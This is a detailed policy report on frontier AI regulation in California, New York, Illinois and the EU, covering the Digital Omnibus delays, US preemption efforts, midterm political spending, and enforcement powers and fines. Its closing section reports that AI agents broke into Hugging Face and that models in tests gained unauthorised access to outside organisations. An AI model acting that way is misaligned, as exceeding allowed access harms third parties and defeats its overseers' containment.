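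An audit can only be as demanding as the rules it checks. SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with a law that required reasonable care. An auditor in Illinois will mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework. That could expose a company that ignores its framework, but it does little to address a framework that is itself poor.

The audit should still matter outside Illinois. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads each of the three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state, which includes practically every major frontier developer. A company can hardly audit its safety practices for Illinois alone. The number of models involved may also grow quickly. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

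California returned to outside checks on AI in September 2026, when Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) and Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405). SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a voluntary scheme in which "independent verification organizations" assess AI systems and models. These organizations can judge whether a model exceeds the minimum legal requirements, according to *SB 813*, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from before the bill's final passage. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

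Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, said it put one of the expert group's main recommendations into law. This is only partly right, because the scheme is voluntary and developers can ignore it. But the two laws may ease the shortage of qualified auditors, which would give developers more auditors to choose from in 2028.

### What came back from SB 1047

The table sets the vetoed bill beside the three state laws and the European rules.

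| Rules | Coverage | Main duties | Outside audit | Bar on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, plus a fine-tuning tier | Reasonable care; safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; incident reports in 72 hours; whistleblower protection | Annual, from 2026 | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| SB 53, California (from January 2026) | Above 10^26 FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Published framework; report at release; summaries on internal use; incident reports in 15 days or 24 hours; whistleblower protection | No; dropped from the bill | No |
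| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Published framework; transparency reports; incident reports in 72 hours | No; in earlier drafts | No; removed by the 2026 amendment |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | Follows California and New York | Published safety practices; incident reports; whistleblower protection | Annual, from 2028 | No |
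| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (from August 2025) | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or by designation | Evaluate and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model; the Code adds a framework and a Model Report | None in the Act; the Code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions | Not express in the Act; signatories to the Code may not proceed with a risk they judge unacceptable |

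The states have mostly revived the parts of SB 1047 that produce information about AI risks. All three require developers to explain in writing how they manage severe risks and to report incidents. California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. SB 53 revives CalCompute, SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster for researchers, but only if the legislature funds it.

SB 53 turns other provisions of SB 1047 into disclosure requirements. Instead of imposing SB 1047's security and testing duties, it requires a large developer to publish its approach to security and follow it, and to summarise any assessments its framework calls for.

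The provisions that would have let the state overrule a developer's judgement have not returned. The ban on release came closest to returning, since it was still in the New York bill that Hochul signed. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and no duties for owners of computing clusters, and law firms' accounts of what New York and Illinois added mention neither.

In SB 53 and New York's amendment, the duty to take reasonable care remains only as a statement of legislative intent, so a developer cannot break the law by ignoring it. SB 53's opening findings state that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and New York's amendment repeats the sentence.

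## What have the efforts to delay, simplify or override the rules achieved?

The companies and governments that disliked these laws kept working against them after they passed. In Europe they asked for more time. In the United States, which had no federal frontier law to delay, they asked Congress and the president to override state laws. By the start of December 2026, the European effort had postponed a large part of the AI Act, but none of the duties for models with systemic risk. The American effort had not overridden any of the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois.

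### The call to stop the clock

In early July 2025, a month before the first duties for GPAI developers began, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, sent the Commission an open letter. They asked for a two-year pause on the rules for GPAI models and high-risk AI systems, meaning systems used in sensitive settings such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement. A Commission spokesman answered within days that there would be no pause.

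The US government also put pressure on the EU. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In April the US mission to the EU objected in writing to the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code anyway, and the GPAI duties began on schedule.

The Commission gave way on high-risk systems, proposing the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Companies had complained that their duties were out of proportion to the risk, that the rules overlapped with product laws, and that standards and national authorities were missing, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird told Euronews (2025) to expect resistance because the Commission had bypassed the usual impact assessments and consultations, and members of Parliament might not want to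 reopen a law they had just adopted.

Negotiators were under pressure because the high-risk rules would apply from 2 August 2026 unless a new law postponed them first. Talks failed on 29 April, but negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May after nine hours, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

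| Rule | Earlier date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | **2 December 2027** |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | **2 August 2028** |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | **2 December 2026** |
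| National test environments for AI ("regulatory sandboxes") | 2 August 2026 | **2 August 2027** |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | **2 December 2026** |
| Duties for GPAI developers, including those for systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

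The delay gives some companies more time to launch systems that may never have to meet the high-risk requirements. Under the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the requirements apply to high-risk systems already on the market at the start date only if their design later changes significantly. Once a company has sold one unit before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the unchanged version to private employers without ever meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

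Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed the problem, with changes "more cosmetic than real". She has a point about the requirements, most of which will still apply from the new dates. But a company that releases its product before December 2027 can avoid them unless it later makes significant changes to the design.

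Parliament and the Council also rejected some of the Commission's proposed loosening. The Commission proposed dropping companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, but lawmakers kept a weaker version of it, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They also restored a strict test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. Parliament suggested the new bans, which were not in the Commission's proposal, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

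### Why the frontier rules kept their dates

The Omnibus leaves unchanged the articles that classify GPAI models, set their developers' duties and give the Commission its enforcement powers over them. It changes one provision on codes of practice. The Commission could previously approve a code through an implementing act, a formal decision that would have given the code general validity across the EU. Now it only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The regulation's stated reason is that codes have limited legal effect anyway. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, so signatories lose little. But the EU has given up one way of adding legal weight to the GPAI code, which Meta refused to sign.

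No recital explains why lawmakers left the rest alone, but the reasons they gave for delaying the high-risk rules are good evidence. The regulation cites delays in writing technical standards and appointing national authorities. Neither problem affected frontier developers much, because they could follow the Code of Practice while they waited for standards, and the Commission alone supervises them.

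One weakness of this explanation is that the Code was also late when the companies wrote their letter in July 2025, yet the Commission refused a pause. It published the Code about a week later. If the drafters had needed another three months, the argument for delaying the frontier rules would have been much like the one that later succeeded for high-risk systems. The Commission had far more control over the Code's timetable than over the standards bodies, which may explain the different outcomes.

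Timing also mattered, because the duties for GPAI developers had applied for more than three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and only enforcement had yet to begin. Postponing the duties would have meant suspending law already in force, and many of the companies it covered had signed the Code.

The number of companies affected probably also mattered. High-risk rules apply to banks, employers, hospitals and manufacturers across Europe, and the Omnibus repeatedly cites the burden on small and medium-sized firms. Its relief for somewhat larger companies covers only those with fewer than 750 employees. The systemic-risk duties fall on a handful of developers, most of them American, who had less support among the governments in the Council. This is an inference from who stood to gain, and the frontier rules also had European opponents, including Mistral, which signed the letter.

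The alarming events of 2026 at most partly explain why the EU targeted its high-risk rules rather than its frontier rules. The Commission had already chosen that target in November 2025. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 came before the provisional deal and may have made negotiators less willing to touch the frontier rules. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, after both Parliament and the Council had voted.

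The enforcement powers became available on 2 August 2026, as scheduled (Wilson Sonsini, 2026; Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale" (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*).

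The Omnibus even increased supervision of frontier developers. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for certain AI systems built on general-purpose models. Under the regulation, this applies when the system and the model come from the same corporate group. A company that makes both a model and the chatbot that runs on it will therefore mostly answer to one regulator. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL warned its members against reading the Omnibus as a general slowdown in enforcement, saying it was "quite the opposite".

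### Ten years, 99 votes to 1

American opponents of state AI laws first tried to block them all at once. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas backed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing these laws, attached to a large budget bill. States that enforced AI rules would have lost federal funding, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that has fought every such proposal.

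On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to remove the moratorium. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later. A second attempt at a moratorium, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The 99 senators who voted against the moratorium did not all oppose preemption in principle. In March 2026 Blackburn herself was promoting a bill to preempt state AI laws, with added protections for children, artists and conservative speech. The moratorium was easy to vote against because it would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without offering any federal rules in exchange.

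### Executive Order 14365

After the administration's efforts failed in Congress, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and made states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The order enlisted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission as well.

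An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state law. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order was issued. The National Law Review reported that by May 2026 the Justice Department had set up its task force, but the Commerce Department's list and the two regulators' proceedings had stalled. On 1 July, however, the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

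The administration had more success with two states that it confronted directly. Colorado had passed a broad law in 2024 on AI systems that make important decisions about people. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new law removes many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the rewrite, but the state gave up much of what the plaintiffs had challenged.

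In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia wrote a frontier-model bill with the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test as SB 53. It would have required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

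Utah is the clearest case of the administration helping to stop a frontier AI law, which it did by sending a letter. The letter probably influenced Utah's Republican leaders more than it would have influenced leaders in New York or Illinois. It did not hurt Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

### From a freeze to a floor

The White House still needed a statute, so on 20 March 2026 it published a four-page legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and for preemption of state laws that impose undue burdens. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, notes that the framework opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. It would have let states keep their general laws protecting children and consumers. It contained no duties for frontier developers and had no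 legal force.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered the states' defenders a compromise in a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, twice as often as Illinois requires. In exchange, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate how companies develop models, but not how people use them. The audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

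*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO union federation and consumer groups attacked its preemption clause. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a joint letter that the industry would use the clause to challenge state measures in court.

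The line between developing a model and using it is also hard to draw. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning that federal duties would replace them. But parts of those laws, such as the duty to report an incident involving a released model, apply after development.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the drafters then split their text into 11 bills for different committees. The safety rules went into a further bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July. It would require developers that train models above 10^26 FLOP to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside review. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main contents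 of the three state laws.

On 19 November, two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that reverses this clause. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the new version as "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as the June draft did. Under the July wording, a state could not add a 72-hour deadline. Under the November outline, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand, and federal law would displace only a rule that gave developers longer than 15 days.

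Deadlines are easy to compare, but a state law may be stricter than the federal one on reporting and weaker on audits. The result would then depend on whether a court compares the laws as a whole or clause by clause, and Trahan had not released the full text. For developers, a floor removes most of the benefit of a federal law, because they would have to meet both the federal standard and the strictest state's.

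### The state of play after the midterms

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup reports that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

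The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but at the end of November the bill was still being revised. Trahan can reintroduce her version in the new Congress, where her party will control the committees.

Passing the bill will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take 290 votes in the House, including 31 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including 11 Republicans. Trump might sign something, but a floor that protects strict state laws is close to the opposite of what he requested in his framework. A stalemate seems at least as likely, and it would leave the state laws in force.

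The states have also become less likely to back away from their AI rules. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House of Representatives, as did one of the architects of Colorado's original law.

It is less clear what the voters wanted. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined the two subjects, a voter angry about electricity bills could have agreed without having any opinion on safety frameworks. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), written just before the vote, noted that AI was widely distrusted in polls but did not yet rank high among the issues deciding votes.

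Even so, the result encouraged European officials. The Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact, hoping a weakened Trump would be easier to persuade.

### What the two sides spent

Two political networks with money from the technology industry fought over AI rules in the midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stricter oversight. Both work through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

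| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million in 2025 by its own account; $50.3 million in its main committee's federal filing | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Main named donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife ($25 million together); investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($12.5 million each in 2025) | Anthropic (half of the money raised) |
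| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 backed, with two races still open | 10 of 17 backed |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the spending totals and results, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives Public First's fundraising. HR News breaks down Leading the Future's money. Leading the Future's two fundraising figures differ partly because the network includes several organisations. One is a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. It opposed state rules and urged Congress to adopt the White House framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

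Leading the Future's higher success rate mostly reflects its choice of candidates, many of whom held safe seats. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that it also backed Obernolte in his June primary. Several of its riskier bets failed. The network spent more than $4.1 million on a South Carolina Senate race and lost a seat that Republicans normally hold easily. In September, Brockman withdrew a further $25 million gift, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

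Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in New York in June. It spent about $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The race may well have frightened other state legislators, but it is poor evidence that the bigger spender wins. Public First was more successful in California, where it gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

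The companies subject to the rules were not united behind the effort to override them. About $40 million of Public First's money came from Anthropic, a frontier developer which is subject to the state laws. Leading the Future's biggest named donors were wealthy individuals, including the president of another frontier developer.

Trade groups also lobbied against individual state bills. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

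In Brussels, the digital industry spends its money on lobbying instead of elections. In late 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the industry's lobbying spending at about €151 million a year, up from €113 million two years earlier. Their figure covers lobbying on all EU digital laws, so it does not show how much companies spent on the AI Act or the Omnibus.

### Rules on uses gave way first

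European companies asked for a two-year delay to both the high-risk rules and the rules on frontier models. They got 16 months for most of the high-risk rules and no delay for frontier models. The American campaign obtained less, although it first demanded ten years without state enforcement and offered no federal rules in return. By June 2026 its allies in the House were offering audits every six months in exchange for a three-year freeze, and by November the leading bill no longer included a commitment to remove the stricter state laws.

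The rules that were easiest to postpone had not yet taken effect, depended on standards or authorities that did not exist, and applied to thousands of ordinary businesses. Europe's high-risk rules fit that description, and Colorado's law on high-risk uses of AI largely did too. Colorado replaced its law before it had been tested in court. The frontier laws imposed a short list of duties on a few very rich companies, many of which had already written safety frameworks. Those companies had less to gain from a delay and could hardly argue that compliance was impossible.

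At least in practical terms, the experience of 2026 counts against the advice of the three governments in 2023, and of Newsom, to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Rules on uses affect far more people and may well prevent more everyday harm, but they also give far more businesses a reason to ask for a delay. Even so, the enacted frontier laws have lasted partly because of earlier concessions, such as the removal of New York's ban on release.

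## What can each regulator do to a developer that breaks the rules?

The European Commission can investigate, fine and restrict a GPAI developer on its own authority, although the developer can then challenge its decisions in court. An American state has to go to court before it can penalize a developer. Under California's and New York's frontier AI laws, the state's attorney general can win at most $3 million for a single violation, while the Commission can fine the largest developers more than €1 billion.

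### From a question to a recall

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with developers a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The AI Office held such talks for a year before August 2026, but it could not compel anyone to answer until then.

The mildest formal power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can demand the documentation that developers must keep, and anything else it needs to assess whether they comply. It does not have to suspect a breach. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer, which can apply even if the developer's model is lawful.

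The AI Office can also test a model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do so when the developer's answers are not enough to judge the developer's compliance or, for upper-tier models only, when it is investigating a systemic risk to the Union, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, where each member state has a seat, but *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the board's role as advisory, so the board has no veto.

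The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these tests work. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Officials can ask for the source code, the model's parameters, the servers it runs on and every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can make the company switch off logging so that it cannot see what they test. They can also bring in outside experts, but must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, though it may rule out some of the people who know these models best.

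Next come the measures on the European Commission's *Article 93* page. The Act says that the Commission may "request" them, which sounds optional, but refusal is a ground for a fine. The Commission can ask for any of the three when "necessary and appropriate", and one of them has a further condition:

- compliance with the duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
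- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

Read literally, the conditions require the Commission to evaluate a model before it can order a better filter, but not before it can order a recall. The Court of Justice would presumably still want strong evidence for a recall. The first item also omits Article 55, so the Commission cannot directly order a developer to carry out its systemic-risk duties. It has to evaluate the model, restrict it or fine the company for the breach.

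A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make them binding and close the matter, and it can reopen any proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the model urgently threatens serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can do this on a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence points to a breach before a full investigation. Since the Act requires no licence, this is the closest the Commission comes to a veto before release.

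The Commission's power to block a release as an interim measure may also be the power most open to challenge. Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 do not mention interim measures. They let the Commission settle the detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, and a developer could argue that blocking a release is more than a procedural detail.

### How the Commission sets a fine

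The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. It must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, but nobody has to have been harmed. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking its duties under the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring a measure under Article 93 or refusing access for an evaluation.

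The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission must also take account of commitments a company has made under a code of practice, so signatories have some reason to expect smaller fines. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Court of Justice of the EU can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

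The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years, so a company gains little by answering slowly. It might gain more by defying an order, because Article 101 expressly authorises only fines. The article refers to periodic penalty payments, which normally accumulate until a company complies, but does not expressly authorise the Commission to impose them.

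### Who does the work in Brussels

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026. Of these, 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic offered access to Mythos, also helps the office.

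McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Soares describes those posts as a proposal that still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so they are poor evidence of what the Office could do in 2026.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strict enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Her advice seems right, because a staff that size could follow a handful of companies closely but could not examine every GPAI developer as closely and also run its own tests on models.

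The Commission has sought outside help with enforcement. Besides the scientific panel, it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another through which companies that build on GPAI models can report a developer. Staff and customers may notice problems that a small office would miss.

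The regulator for frontier developers already exists. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states, according to Marcelin.

### What California's attorney general could have done

Under SB 1047, the state's attorney general would have been the main enforcer and could have sued developers that broke the law. The law firm Pillsbury puts the maximum civil penalty at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. Given the bill's $100 million cost threshold, the maximum for a first violation involving a model trained from scratch would always have exceeded $10 million.

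After the August 2024 amendments, the state could have sought that money for breaches of a developer's main duties only if there was harm or an imminent threat. Before any harm or imminent threat, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, an order to stop doing something or to put it right. Californian courts require a threat of irreparable injury, which is easier to show for the release of a dangerous model than for a missed audit, so a developer that neglected its paperwork but hurt nobody might have faced no serious sanction.

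The attorney general would have had good documents to use as evidence. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required developers to keep their safety protocols and test results while the model was in public use and for five years afterward. In its annual compliance statement, a developer also had to assess the risk that its protocol would fail to prevent a critical harm even if followed. That assessment could have been valuable in a lawsuit. But the duties to hand over documents did not include giving the state access to the model, so the attorney general would have relied on the developer's tests, the auditor's report and anything uncovered in a lawsuit.

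### A million dollars per violation

SB 53, which California passed after SB 1047 failed, dropped SB 1047's link between penalties and computing costs. It sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2026). An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

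A large frontier developer risks this penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section does not mention them. The section also does not explain how to count violations. If a company fails to report five incidents, the state can plausibly claim $5 million, but it is less clear how many violations a company commits by ignoring one promise in its framework for a year.

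New York's RAISE Act punishes the same failures. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 allowed $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. The old text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), also let the attorney general seek an injunction. The new penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, provides only for monetary penalties.

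These laws are stricter than SB 1047 would have been in that they let the state penalise a company for breaking its safety framework even if nobody was hurt or in immediate danger.

### A developer with 40 billion in turnover

The table shows the most a developer could pay for one violation if it has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion a year and trained its model with computing power worth $500 million. For simplicity, the amounts use an exchange rate of one euro to one dollar.

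| Law | Ceiling | Breach without harm or imminent danger | First breach, with harm | Later breach, with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | None for the main duties | $50 million | $150 million |
| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
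| RAISE Act, New York | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |

Suppose a developer promised in its safety framework to test whether its model helps people make chemical weapons, then released the model without running the test, and nobody was hurt. The Commission could treat this as a breach of the duty to evaluate the model, although it would probably set the fine for a harmless first offence far below the maximum. Under SB 1047, California could have won a penalty only by showing that the release was an imminent threat. Under SB 53, it can seek up to $1 million for the broken promise, and perhaps another $1 million if the developer publicly claimed to have run the test.

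This company takes in about $1 million every 13 minutes. The maximum European fine would cost it 11 days of turnover, and SB 1047's first penalty about 11 hours. The state penalties alone are too small to deter a company of this size. They may still matter because a lawsuit is public, and a finding that a company ignored its own safety promises could worry customers and investors.

A smaller company with an equally expensive model and a turnover of 200 million would face a European maximum of €15 million, the fixed amount, because 3 per cent of its turnover would be only 6 million. SB 1047 would still have allowed a first penalty of $50 million. California and New York would impose no penalty, because their penalty clauses apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. For a model with $500 million of training compute, the European maximum exceeds SB 1047's first penalty once turnover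 passes about 1.7 billion, so SB 1047 would have been harsher than the AI Act on heavily funded start-ups but not on large established companies.

For the large company, losing the European market could cost more than the fine. If a quarter of its turnover came from the EU and depended on this model, it would lose 1.2 billion in sales within about six weeks of withdrawing the model.

### The summer intrusions

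The Hugging Face break-in gave the Commission a reason to use its powers almost as soon as it received them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic said its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in tests that should have kept them away from real systems.

Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express. This contradicts Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a blog post, though he may not have known about the private briefings. The officials did not say how soon the companies had come forward, so their account does not show whether either met the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity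 breaches.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August, probably on the 24th. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI developers in the EU, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, was already reporting the requests on 26 August. Virkkunen posted about the requests on the weekend of 29 August, which may explain Mondaq's date.

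The Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, but it may not have suspected most of them of safety violations. According to Mondaq, these companies had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. The Commission asked them about the summaries and about copyright. A separate set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

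The letters' title, "Simple request for information", could mislead recipients. For certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it answers incorrectly. The rules for GPAI models don't include that option, and a company can be fined for failing to comply.

According to Rhein-Zeitung (2026), Virkkunen said in October that the recipients of binding requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. She thought companies' warnings about their own products might partly be marketing, but added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That was her opinion, and the Commission would still have to meet the Act's conditions before keeping such a model off the market.

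That month the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the intrusions, including whether any organisations in the EU had been affected, according to Bloomberg. The answer matters because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", and Hugging Face is an American company.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information, which are the mildest of its formal powers, and was assessing the replies.

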